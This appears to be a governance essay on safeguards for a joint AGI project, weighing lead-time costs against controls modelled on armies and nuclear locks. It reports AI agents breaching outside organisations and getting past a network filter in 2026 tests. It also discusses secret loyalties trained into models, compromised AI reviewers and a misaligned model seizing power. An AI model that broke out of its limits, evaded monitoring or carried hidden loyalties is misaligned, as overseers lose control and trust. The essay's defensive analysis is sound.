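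These estimates are only a rough guide to the American lead over China. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, including those of Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot, but a Chinese developer could have a better model that it has not released. American companies also test models for months before releasing them. A model that matches another on a test may be worse at the long, unfamiliar tasks that AI research involves.

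The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on an index of model ability published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Within weeks, a newer Anthropic model had overtaken both. For an American company working alone, a one-month delay from a check could easily mean losing first place. If these companies all worked for the joint project, its lead would be the gap to the best developer outside it.

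If the leaders slowed down, their followers might slow down too, because part of the followers' speed comes from studying the leaders' released models and copying methods that have already worked. The project could then be delayed longer than the arithmetic implies without being overtaken, although a rival with good ideas of its own would not have to wait for the leaders.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

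In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had since paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations in tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

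Two weeks is less than 3 percent of an 18-month project. Stopping completely for two weeks every six months would add less than 8 percent to a project's time, well within the limit for a six-month lead. OpenAI did not stop completely, so it may have lost less than two weeks. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended, and Astra was joint first on the Artificial Analysis index four days later.

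This is encouraging but not strong evidence that a project can pause without losing much of its lead. OpenAI had probably done most of Astra's training before the pause, so any setback would show up in later models. Anthropic also held back some of its work that summer, which would have limited how much it could gain on OpenAI.

OpenAI's second, broader pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got past a network filter. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By the end of September, two new Anthropic models were ahead of Astra on the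 index. The pause can hardly explain their lead, because Anthropic launched the better of them on 22 September and must have trained it earlier. But the pause could make it harder for OpenAI to catch up.

In each of these pauses, the company could stop on its own authority and restart without asking a foreign government. In a joint project, a six-of-nine vote on restarting would add about a week to each stop if governments took a week on average to reply, and more if several held out for concessions.

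### Whether pooling would widen the lead

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if Western AI development were merged into one project. Pooling computing power could speed up the work and increase the American lead over China. The United States could then go more slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence without losing its lead. Davidson and Hadshar think time for safety work would be especially valuable in that period.

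They give several reasons to doubt that the lead would grow. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer separate teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even with a comfortable lead, politicians might find it hard to pause if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

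China's response would make a large difference. In the example with an 18-month project and a six-month lead, suppose both sides pooled their resources and worked a quarter faster. The project would need 14.4 months and its rival 19.2, so the lead would shrink to 4.8 months. The limit on checks would fall back from 67 to 33 percent. Pooling helps the project stay ahead only if the project gains more from it than its rival does.

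An international project might also slow its rival. Forethought points out that a consortium could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips and would leave fewer potential adversaries. If chip controls slowed the rival by a tenth, it would need about 26.7 months instead of 24, and the limit without any gain from pooling would rise from 33 to 48 percent. Only new restrictions would count, since the United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China. Excluded countries might also react by stealing model weights, cutting corners on safety or even attacking data centres. Forethought therefore proposes offering them substantial benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

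Some checks can protect a project's lead even though they slow the work, because they make theft less likely. Theft could end a lead faster than any voting rule would. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that theft wipes out a six-month lead, making the lead worth 4.2 months on average. A security measure that cut the chance to 10 percent would leave the project better off even if it delayed work by up to 1.3 months.

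Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that merging would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very uncertain. They also doubt that it would significantly improve America's chances of reaching AGI first. They say they could be wrong, for example if China lacked the computing power to respond or the merger went unusually well. Forethought's more recent plan favours an international project despite the same worry about bureaucracy. Neither note estimates the size of these effects.

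The difference may depend mostly on what the members merge. A government could combine chips and electricity while several companies kept separate research teams, which would preserve some competition between ideas. Forethought's plan allows this, since the project could hire more than one company. Forethought also suggests that governments could promise to buy chips years in advance, commission power stations and relax planning rules for data centres. Those measures would speed up the work without putting every researcher under one management, but governments could also use most of them to help private companies without any pooling.

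### When delay is part of the aim

Some people favor checks partly because they would slow progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace AI progress and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to accept evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, and President Trump said the United States would not slow down.

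If slower progress is desirable, the months that checks add do harm only if a less careful rival gains from them. An agreement that slows both sides avoids this. In the same example, if checks lengthened both sides' work by 40 percent, the project would take 25.2 months and its rival 33.6. The project's lead would grow from 6 months to 8.4, whereas if only the project accepted the checks, the rival would finish first. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported, though a dialogue is far short of shared limits on training.

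Supporters of a slowdown still have reason to care what causes the delay. If nobody tests a model during the month it takes nine governments to reply, the project loses a month of its lead and learns nothing about the model. Forethought would accept reaching AGI earlier in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. By that standard, a fast project that can stop for three months when its testers find a problem is better than one that loses the same three months to routine approvals.

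## Which checks restrain a seizure of power at the least cost

Most rich democracies have strong armies and control them without palace guards, bans on joint exercises or commands given to relatives. The founders of a joint AGI project might therefore be able to guard against a seizure of power without weakening the project the way Saddam Hussein weakened his army. They could copy the way democracies control soldiers, or the controls on nuclear weapons, which apply to one rare decision and leave most military work alone.

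### How democracies control strong armies

Legislatures limit armies partly by controlling their funding. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and the English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. American officers swear to support the Constitution rather than the president, and they must refuse clearly unlawful orders. Boards of senior officers recommend most promotions, so officers advance mainly by doing their jobs well.

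Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that a government controls its army best by leaving military matters to professional officers, who in return stay out of politics. If he was right, a government can have an army that is both skilled and obedient.

Open government may also help. Powell expected democracies to spend military money on national security because the public can see where it goes, whereas autocrats can hand it to officers as allowances. His data on disputes fit this account. As military funding rose, autocrats lost their incentive to use foreign disputes as a distraction, while democracies kept using them that way. This evidence is indirect because the data on disputes don't show how governments spent the money.

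Elections alone do not seem to make an army fight well. In Biddle and Long's battle data, more democratic attackers lost more soldiers per defender after controlling for coups, education and other factors. It is also unclear how much the democratic methods do to prevent coups. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) links harmful military practices to regimes that face a significant threat of a coup. Most democracies face little threat, so they may avoid these practices because they don't need them, rather than because law and professional norms prevent coups better.

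France in 1961 is a harder test, because it was a democracy whose officers did rebel. Four retired generals seized Algiers in April to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. He appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days. The government then disbanded the parachute regiment that had led it. Law and norms seem to have worked here, but they depended on thousands of people who could refuse an order, and a plotter with loyal AI systems would need far fewer of those people.

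The norm that soldiers obey civilians can also weaken. *Erosion by Deference* (2021), a study of generals in American policymaking, discusses President Trump's intention in June 2020 to use the military against protesters. Former defence secretary James Mattis and two retired chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publicly condemned the idea. The study treats their statements as a sign that senior soldiers now think it proper to use political power to constrain a president. Someone who feared a presidential seizure of power might welcome them. The two views are hard to reconcile because obedience to civilians protects the public only while the civilians obey the law.

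Dividing authority among civilians creates a related problem. The US Constitution makes both the president and Congress responsible for the armed forces. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, accepts that this arrangement is an important check on the president, but argues that an assertive legislature is likely to weaken civilian control as a whole. Officers who dislike the answer they get from one branch can seek a better one from the other. Project staff who reported to nine governments would have many more chances to do this.

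### Getting control and strength together

Dictators may also be able to avoid some of the military damage from coup-proofing. *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (Dan Reiter, 2020) examines how rulers can consolidate political control while maximising military power. They can do both only with methods of control that leave training, promotion and command intact.

Generous military funding is one candidate. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell's study of coups from 1961 to 2000, found that it deterred coup attempts, although he expected it to make any attempt that did occur more likely to succeed.

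Nazi Germany used such methods with mixed results. From August 1934 its soldiers swore personal obedience to Hitler, and he later paid his senior commanders secret allowances and gave some of them country estates. The army remained formidable for years, so these measures evidently did it little immediate harm. But Hitler also had the SS as a rival force, and he dismissed generals who disagreed with him, which sometimes did the army great harm. Even so, army officers nearly killed him in July 1944.

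An AGI project could use the same principle in a more respectable way by paying its researchers well and giving them secure jobs. They would have less reason to sell secrets or join a plot, and the project could recruit more easily. This would do little to restrain a head of government, who could gain much more than a salary by seizing power.

### Whether a new body could start with good norms

The League of Nations is a useful precedent because it had to create an international staff from nothing. Its first secretary-general, Eric Drummond, decided in 1919 that his officials should serve the League and not their own governments. Many did, but by the 1930s some of the Italian and German officials were openly working for their governments. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids member states to try to influence them. The Soviet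 Union still expected its citizens at the UN to serve Soviet interests.

A new body can adopt a good rule on its first day, but it cannot know whether staff will follow it until a government pressures them. An AGI project might not come under serious pressure until its models are already powerful enough to be worth seizing.

National law could strengthen the norm. Suppose an American president orders an American engineer to copy the project's weights in breach of the treaty. If US law supports the president, the engineer must either help breach the treaty or face prison. If Congress has made such an order a crime, she can refuse on the same grounds as an officer who refuses an unlawful order. The founders could require every member to pass such a law before the project starts. A legislature could repeal it later, but that would take time and warn the other members.

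In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts to design several institutions for a project run by the US government alone. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block key decisions, such as training a new model or widening its permissions. Either the leadership or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who objected to a decision could use a formal channel that had to resolve the dispute, and someone else would speak for them to keep their names secret. In a joint project, that person could come from a different country.

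She also recommends a fast route for urgent warnings, modelled on the CRITIC system for American intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In coup-proofed armies, by contrast, frightened officers hide bad news. A similar channel would help an AGI project detect both plots and dangerous models, so it comes close to being a check that doesn't reduce performance. Its main drawback would be false alarms.

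Norms among the human staff will protect a project less as AI systems take over more of the work. Forethought therefore recommends writing rules into the documents that describe how models should behave. For example, models that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. A project could then give its AI workforce good norms from the start, which the League could not do with people. But the people who control training could also remove those norms from every copy at once.

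### Nuclear locks and the problem of always and never

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than ordinary armies for checks on single decisions. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver calls the central difficulty the "always/never" problem. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

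The American coded locks began as a way to control weapons shared with allies. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied troops could guard the weapons and train to use them, but could not set them off without a code from the Americans. Later locks disabled a weapon after too many wrong guesses.

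The two-person rule forbids anyone who handles nuclear weapons from being alone with one. Each person in the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Some invented figures show how this rule affects both requirements. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders, and one in 100 would fail to act on a valid order. If officers behave independently, requiring two of them cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to one in a million, but it raises the chance that a valid order fails from 1 percent to about 2 percent. With three officers, any two of whom can act, the chance of an unauthorised launch is about three in a million and the chance that a valid order fails is about 0.03 percent. The founders could therefore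 want spare key holders as well as a high threshold.

Commanders objected that a lock might jam, or that the code might not arrive after an attack had destroyed communications. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that entering them could not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied that it had ever used such a code. For decades the US Navy put no coded locks on its missile submarines, because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders. It relied instead on requiring several crew members to cooperate. According to a 2007 BBC investigation, the Royal Navy resisted locks on the grounds that its officers could be trusted.

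Some presidents also loosened control so that the weapons could be used in an emergency. Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. The known drawbacks of these controls are mostly extra procedures, resentment among officers and the risk of failure, though no war has tested how often the locks would fail. The locks do not seem to have stopped bomber crews from training or missile engineers from talking to one another.

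An AGI project could use similar controls with less disruption to its work. A missile crew may have only minutes to act on an order, but a project seldom needs to release model weights within the hour. It could therefore accept a strict lock that sometimes delayed a valid request by a day. Kill switches would have to work immediately, because one that fails during a seizure may be useless the next day. Engineers would have to test them regularly on small parts of the system, as the military tests its communications.

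American nuclear locks and the two-person rule restrain subordinates, but the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. A joint AGI project would also need protection from the people at the top, so the closer precedent is the 60 Thor missiles that the United States stationed in England between 1958 and 1963. British crews operated the missiles, while an American officer held the key that armed the warheads, so neither government could use them without the other. But the arrangement covered only weapons in Britain, and the United States had thousands more. If a member of the project has its own advanced AI, a shared key to the project's model will do little to restrain that member.

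### How an AI project differs from an army

The founders' checks should do less harm than coup-proofing because the founders would check one another rather than their own subordinates. A project manager does not have to fear that an able researcher will take his job by force, so he has no reason to prefer a weak one. The founders can also agree on the checks in advance and explain them to staff. But they will bargain over every shared decision, a drawback Saddam could avoid by deciding alone.

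Occasional checks set back a laboratory much less than an army, because research can usually wait for a review. A training run can stop for an hour and lose almost nothing, while a division under attack that waits an hour for orders may lose the battle. This advantage would shrink if AI systems greatly sped up research. At ten times the present pace, a week's delay would lose as much progress as ten weeks' delay does now, and a rival working at the same pace could use that week to catch up.

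Computing power can also replace some coordination. If two sealed teams cannot share results, each can rerun the experiments it needs from the other. If this duplicated a fifth of the experiments, a project with spare chips would finish at nearly the same time, and the added cost would be mostly electricity. An army cannot make up for poor cooperation between infantry and artillery by repeating a battle. However, chips may be scarce, and a team will not know to repeat an experiment it has never heard of.

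AI systems could likewise reduce the time people spend reviewing code, by reading every change within minutes and leaving only the suspicious ones for human reviewers to concentrate on. But Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems, which could pass a secret loyalty on to each new generation. Adding more copies of a compromised model as reviewers would not help, because they would all share its loyalty. The project would need reviewers with different origins, preferably including older models that it had trained before anyone had much reason to tamper with them.

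An army fails mainly by losing to an enemy, but an AGI project can also fail by finishing first with a model that nobody can control. Some checks are therefore more valuable than the military comparison implies, because an auditor who tests whether a model is loyal to one president may also find a dangerous aim that nobody intended. Forethought notes that a misaligned model might help a project's leaders stage a coup and then take power from them. A check that delayed such a model would make the project safer even if no member had planned a seizure.

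Most of these differences make checks less of a burden for an AI project than for an army, at least before research speeds up. The main exception is automation, because a rule that requires two people works only if people still do the job.

### What each check would cost

The direct cost of an approval depends on how often it happens, how long it takes and how much work stops in the meantime. With 250 working days in a year, the share of work lost is

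*n* × *w* × *s* / 250

where *n* is the number of approvals a year, *w* is the wait in working days and *s* is the share of the project's work that stops. Four votes a year on new models, each taking five days and holding up a tenth of the work, would cost 0.8 percent. Approving 100 experiments a year, with a wait of one day that held up a quarter of the work each time, would cost 10 percent and lengthen the project by about 11 percent. A second person's approval for access to the weights might happen 500 times a year, but if it took ten minutes and held up only a hundredth of the work, the loss would be about 0.04 percent.

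Audits can be tied to the growth of the models. Hastings-Woodhouse wants reports every quarter, whenever effective computing grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Effective computing is the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective computing grew tenfold in a year, these rules would require about 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3 rounds of tests, respectively. Even the strictest rule would rarely interrupt research, particularly if auditors worked while training continued. She also wants the threshold for reporting an ability to be well below the threshold for a pause, so that the project has time to prepare.

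Logging slows work even less, because software can automatically record who used a model and what they asked it to do. Staff may become cautious if they think managers will read every conversation, so the project might let reviewers see the logs only for a stated reason. Storing copies with several members would make it hard for one of them to delete the evidence.

A digital fingerprint of the weights is probably the least burdensome check. A program called a hash function turns the file of weights into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a different string. If the weights took up four terabytes and a computer could process a gigabyte a second, computing the fingerprint would take about 67 minutes. Several computers working together could do it faster.

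Nobody has measured these costs in an AGI project, so the costs in the next table are judgements based on these examples and on the evidence from armies.

| Check | How often it acts | What it stops | Closest military practice | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of weights | Once per model, then at each comparison | Tampering after training | Seals on stored weapons | Very low |
| Logs of model use | All the time, without a wait | Misuse that depends on secrecy | Records of orders | Low |
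| Rules on legitimate use, trained into models | At every request | Improper orders to AI systems | Duty to refuse unlawful orders | Low, apart from mistaken refusals |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Several times a day | Theft or misuse by one insider | Two-person rule | Low |
| Outside audits | A few times a year | Secret loyalties and false reports | Independent inspectors | Low to moderate |
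| Supermajority votes on new models | A few times a year | Use of a model for one member's ends | Political approval of nuclear use | Low if rare, high if routine |
| Shared keys | When staff load a stored model | Seizure of stored weights | Coded locks; Thor's two keys | Low |
| Kill switches | Almost never | Continued use after a seizure | None close | Low unless one member can cause long stops |
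| Several people reviewing all code | At every change | Hidden changes to training | Countersigning of orders | Moderate; lower with trusted AI reviewers |
| Computing split among countries | All the time | Total control by the host country | Rival forces in separate bases | Moderate |
| Sealed research teams | All the time | Leaks and large conspiracies | Limits on contact and joint training | High |
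| Senior posts reserved by nationality | At each appointment | Control of the staff by one country | Loyalty selection | High |

The checks that disrupt the project most are also the ones that most resemble the practices that weakened Iraq's army. They affect who does the work and whether people can talk to each other, so researchers encounter them every day. The less disruptive checks mostly limit access to a finished model or govern rare decisions. Rules trained into models are a partial exception because they apply to every request, but a well-designed rule would affect almost none of the project's ordinary work.

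### Cheap checks that are also weak

A fingerprint can prove that nobody has changed a model since a certain moment, but not that the model was trustworthy then, so it offers no protection against a secret loyalty introduced during training. It is therefore of little use without an audit, since the project may be preserving a compromised model. Logs have a similar weakness if nobody reads them, or if the person misusing the system also controls the software that writes them.

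Audits might also miss a secret loyalty, especially if the auditor can see only the finished model and not the training data and code. Wider access creates a greater security risk, but the audit with the least risk may detect too little to be the best choice.

Checks that a leader can switch off provide the least protection when that leader tries to seize power. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards in the process, but it expects some to be harder for one person to remove, such as government oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces. The founders could consider whether one person could remove each item in the table. Rules trained into a model are weak if the director can order a new version without them, but much stronger if the new version needs an outside audit and a vote before anyone can use it.

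A plotter will also look for the easiest route. Suppose stolen weights, a secret loyalty and misuse inside the project each carry a 4 percent chance of a seizure, for a total of 12 percent. A very strong check that removes nine-tenths of the risk from stolen weights lowers the total to 8.4 percent. Three weaker checks that each halve one of the risks lower it to 6 percent. The strong check helps even less if plotters who cannot steal the weights turn to another route. For the same money, a project would usually do better to cover every route moderately well, and then strengthen whichever check its testers found easiest to defeat.

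Checks that each place little burden on the project can work together, because a plotter would need to defeat all of them to avoid detection. A log might show that someone loaded a model at night, a fingerprint might show that the model had changed, and a colleague who saw it happen might report it through a dissent channel. This helps only if different people control the checks. A security chief in charge of all three could evade detection alone, as Nazim Kzar nearly did in Iraq.

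### Relying on shareholders and ordinary law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model, open global investment, that would avoid most of these special institutions. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety as it does in other industries. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom argues that familiar property and company laws may be more reliable than a system invented for AGI, and that powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to defend those laws.

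This arrangement would probably hinder AGI development less than a joint government project would, because managers could hire on merit, choose their own suppliers and run experiments without foreign approval. Governments could also set it up sooner, because it is close to what already exists. Rival countries that bought shares might feel slightly less need to race, though Bostrom does not expect shareholding alone to make them abandon their own projects.

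The protection depends on how the company distributes votes. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, each ordinary share carries one vote, and each share in a class that could go to key founding parties carries 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1 percent of the total and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes, even if millions of people owned the other shares. Shareholders with enough votes to matter would still see accounts and reports rather than the model's weights, so they would need outside auditors to find any secret loyalties a chief executive had built into the model.

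Ordinary law can restrain a president. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he gave them back. But the case took eight weeks, and the ruling worked because Truman obeyed it. A president who had controlled an AGI for eight weeks might be able to ignore the court.

Property law also protects the value of shares better than it protects shareholders' influence. The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. An American government could therefore pass a law to buy out every foreign investor at a fair price, which would give it sole control of the company. Bostrom suggests safeguards against this, including data centres in several countries and chips that a group of parties could disable together. These would bring back some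 of the drawbacks of a joint project, but the company could keep its normal management and staff.
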